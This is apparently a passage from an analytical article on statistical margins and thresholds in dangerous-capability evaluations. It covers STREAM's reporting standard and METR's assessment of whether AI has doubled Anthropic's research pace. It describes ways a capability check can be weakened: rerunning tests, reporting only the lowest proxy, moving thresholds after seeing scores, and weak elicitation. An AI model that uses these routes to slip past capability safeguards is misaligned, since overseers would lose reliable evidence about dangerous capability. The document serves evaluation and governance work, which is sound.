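Lowering the limit quickly increases the number of false alarms. Suppose there are 100 models with a capability of 10 and five with a capability of 40. Acting on every estimate over 19.7 would flag about seven of the weak models and almost certainly all five strong ones. Lowering the limit to 13.3 would flag about 29 weak models and hardly improve detection of the strong ones. The lower limit helps mainly with systems very close to the threshold, where it raises the detection rate from 95% to 99%.

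Improving the test usually works better than widening the margin. With half the scatter and the 19-to-1 rule, the share of systems flagged at a capability of 20 would fall from 52% to 6%. Developers can also match the response to the evidence, starting with measures that are easy to adopt and reverse, much as OpenAI did before it classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

The cost rule depends on the ratio of M to F, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten for a pathogen or a cyberattack. People who disagree about the ratio will disagree about the margin, but stating the ratio at least lets them see why.

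### Repeated tests and thresholds chosen late

The error rate of 5% applies to one test of one system. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all with a true capability of exactly 30, and releases any version that the test puts below the threshold. If the errors were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one version passes. To bring that chance back to 5%, the developer could set the error rate for each version at 0.5%. The guard band would then grow from 10.3 to 19.7 points, and a version would need an estimate of about 10 or lower to pass.

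Versions of the same model share many quirks, so their errors are not independent and the true figure would be lower than 40%. Repeated passes are also less reassuring, because if one version scores too low from handling the proxy's tools badly, the next nine probably will too.

Repeated testing produces far fewer false results when each model is clearly more capable than the last. If capability starts at 10 and rises by 5 points with each model, the chance of at least one false "above" before the series reaches the threshold of 30 is about 2%. The chance of at least one false "below" among models at or above 30 is about 7%, and most of that comes from the model at exactly 30. Evaluators therefore need to correct for repeated tests mainly when a developer can choose among versions of similar capability or rerun an evaluation until it gives the desired answer.

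Setting a threshold after seeing the score can remove safeguards even though the confidence bound, which doesn't depend on the threshold, remains valid. Suppose the new system has a 95% upper bound of 50.3. The developer could move the threshold from 30 to 51 and truthfully report that the system is below it, but the safeguards attached to a capability of 30 would no longer apply.

Choosing which test to report after seeing the results invalidates the bound. If evaluators run two proxies with independent errors and report only the lower estimate, they will wrongly conclude that a system at the threshold is below it nearly 10% of the time instead of 5%.

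Changing a threshold can be reasonable, since the first attempt at defining one is often poor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. After such a change, readers can't compare the old verdict with the new one unless the developer also reports how the new model does against the old threshold.

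### STREAM's 60% rule

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. One of its 28 criteria is that developers state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those ranges before or after running the test. Another is that they state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong.

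The standard includes a sample answer for a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which human novices score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, but a score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that it has the skill, so further testing is needed.

This asymmetry arises because the proxy is easier than the target. A model may beat novices at picking the right option and still be useless in the lab, but one that can't beat them is unlikely to be able to guide someone through a real experiment. Because an easy proxy overstates capability, it weakens a claim that the model is above the threshold. It also strengthens a claim that the model is below, which can partly offset the usual weakness of such negative claims.

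The rule would still need a guard band. Another of STREAM's examples is a test with 48 questions. If the troubleshooting test also had 48, all independent and marked right or wrong, a model with a true success rate of 60% would score below 60% nearly half the time. Evaluators could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 60% only if the model got 22 or fewer questions right (46%). The novices' average also has error, which would widen the guard band further.

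According to the example answer, about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most misuse would not involve. A model that scored 70% on the relevant questions and 30% on the others would score 58% overall. The rule would treat that overall score as strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, even though its score on the relevant questions suggests it may have it.

A low score is informative only if the model made a real attempt and had the right tools. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of current reports often can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model's abilities, weak elicitation or active safeguards. Under their standard, developers should describe both the elicitation and the safeguards. The standard covers only how well a developer reports an evaluation, so a report could meet every criterion even if the threshold was badly chosen.

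### Anthropic and two years of progress in one

In 2026, a claim about the threshold in Anthropic's policy for how much AI speeds up the company's own research depended on a number very close to the limit. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July as having two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that by the time the company reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

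Anthropic's evidence that it was below its earlier threshold was already weak in February. The automated tests were saturated, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk because of its size and wording, and because accurate answers to such questions are known to be hard to get. Even if all 16 had agreed, up to 17% of similar staff could disagree (95% upper bound).

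In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. Anthropic expressed even more doubt in the private version of the risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

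An estimate of 1.97 can support a claim of "below two" only if its standard error is less than 0.02, because otherwise the 95% upper bound is above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic intends the threshold as an early warning.

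METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November along with the review, used benchmark results that included unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). On this analysis the acceleration is clear, since the whole interval is well above 1. The analysis doesn't settle whether the factor is above two, since one-sided 95% bounds would be roughly 1.6 and 2.6. If the interval is taken at face value, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor exceeds two. By the cost rule, Anthropic should then act if a miss would be more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

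The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

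The benchmark index may also be running out of hard tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, points out that most of the benchmarks behind such an index are below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which makes that model's score less certain. The problem should be worse for the stronger unreleased models, which largely determine the recent slope.

The proxy also differs from what the policy describes, because the index measures well-specified tasks rather than overall progress. METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's is the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. If the policy's baseline were 20% faster than METR's, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

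The policy's condition about causes is easier to meet. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the overall factor is 1.9, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7. This is enough if AI only has to be a plausible main cause of a doubling, but not if AI has to double the pace by itself.

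METR based its overall judgement on interviews and internal data as well as benchmarks. Most of the staff involved thought that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence these staff found most informative, so outsiders can check the benchmark estimate better than the overall judgement. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted this drawback but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

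Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

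METR's interval neither confirms nor contradicts that statement. Whether the observed pace has doubled is still undecided, but the policy also counts an expected doubling. This wording works like a guard band, because it lets Anthropic act before the measurements prove that the pace has doubled. It suits a rising quantity, since a slope fitted to a year of results lags behind the current pace. But a forecast has no known error rate, and outsiders can't calculate one while the evidence is redacted.

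The same wording makes the August conclusion harder to defend. The central estimate was just under two, so Anthropic could say that it had not met the threshold only if it also expected the pace not to rise much further. A rule that required the upper bound to be below two would have left the case undecided in August. If Anthropic had treated undecided cases as crossings, its obligations would have begun about three months earlier.
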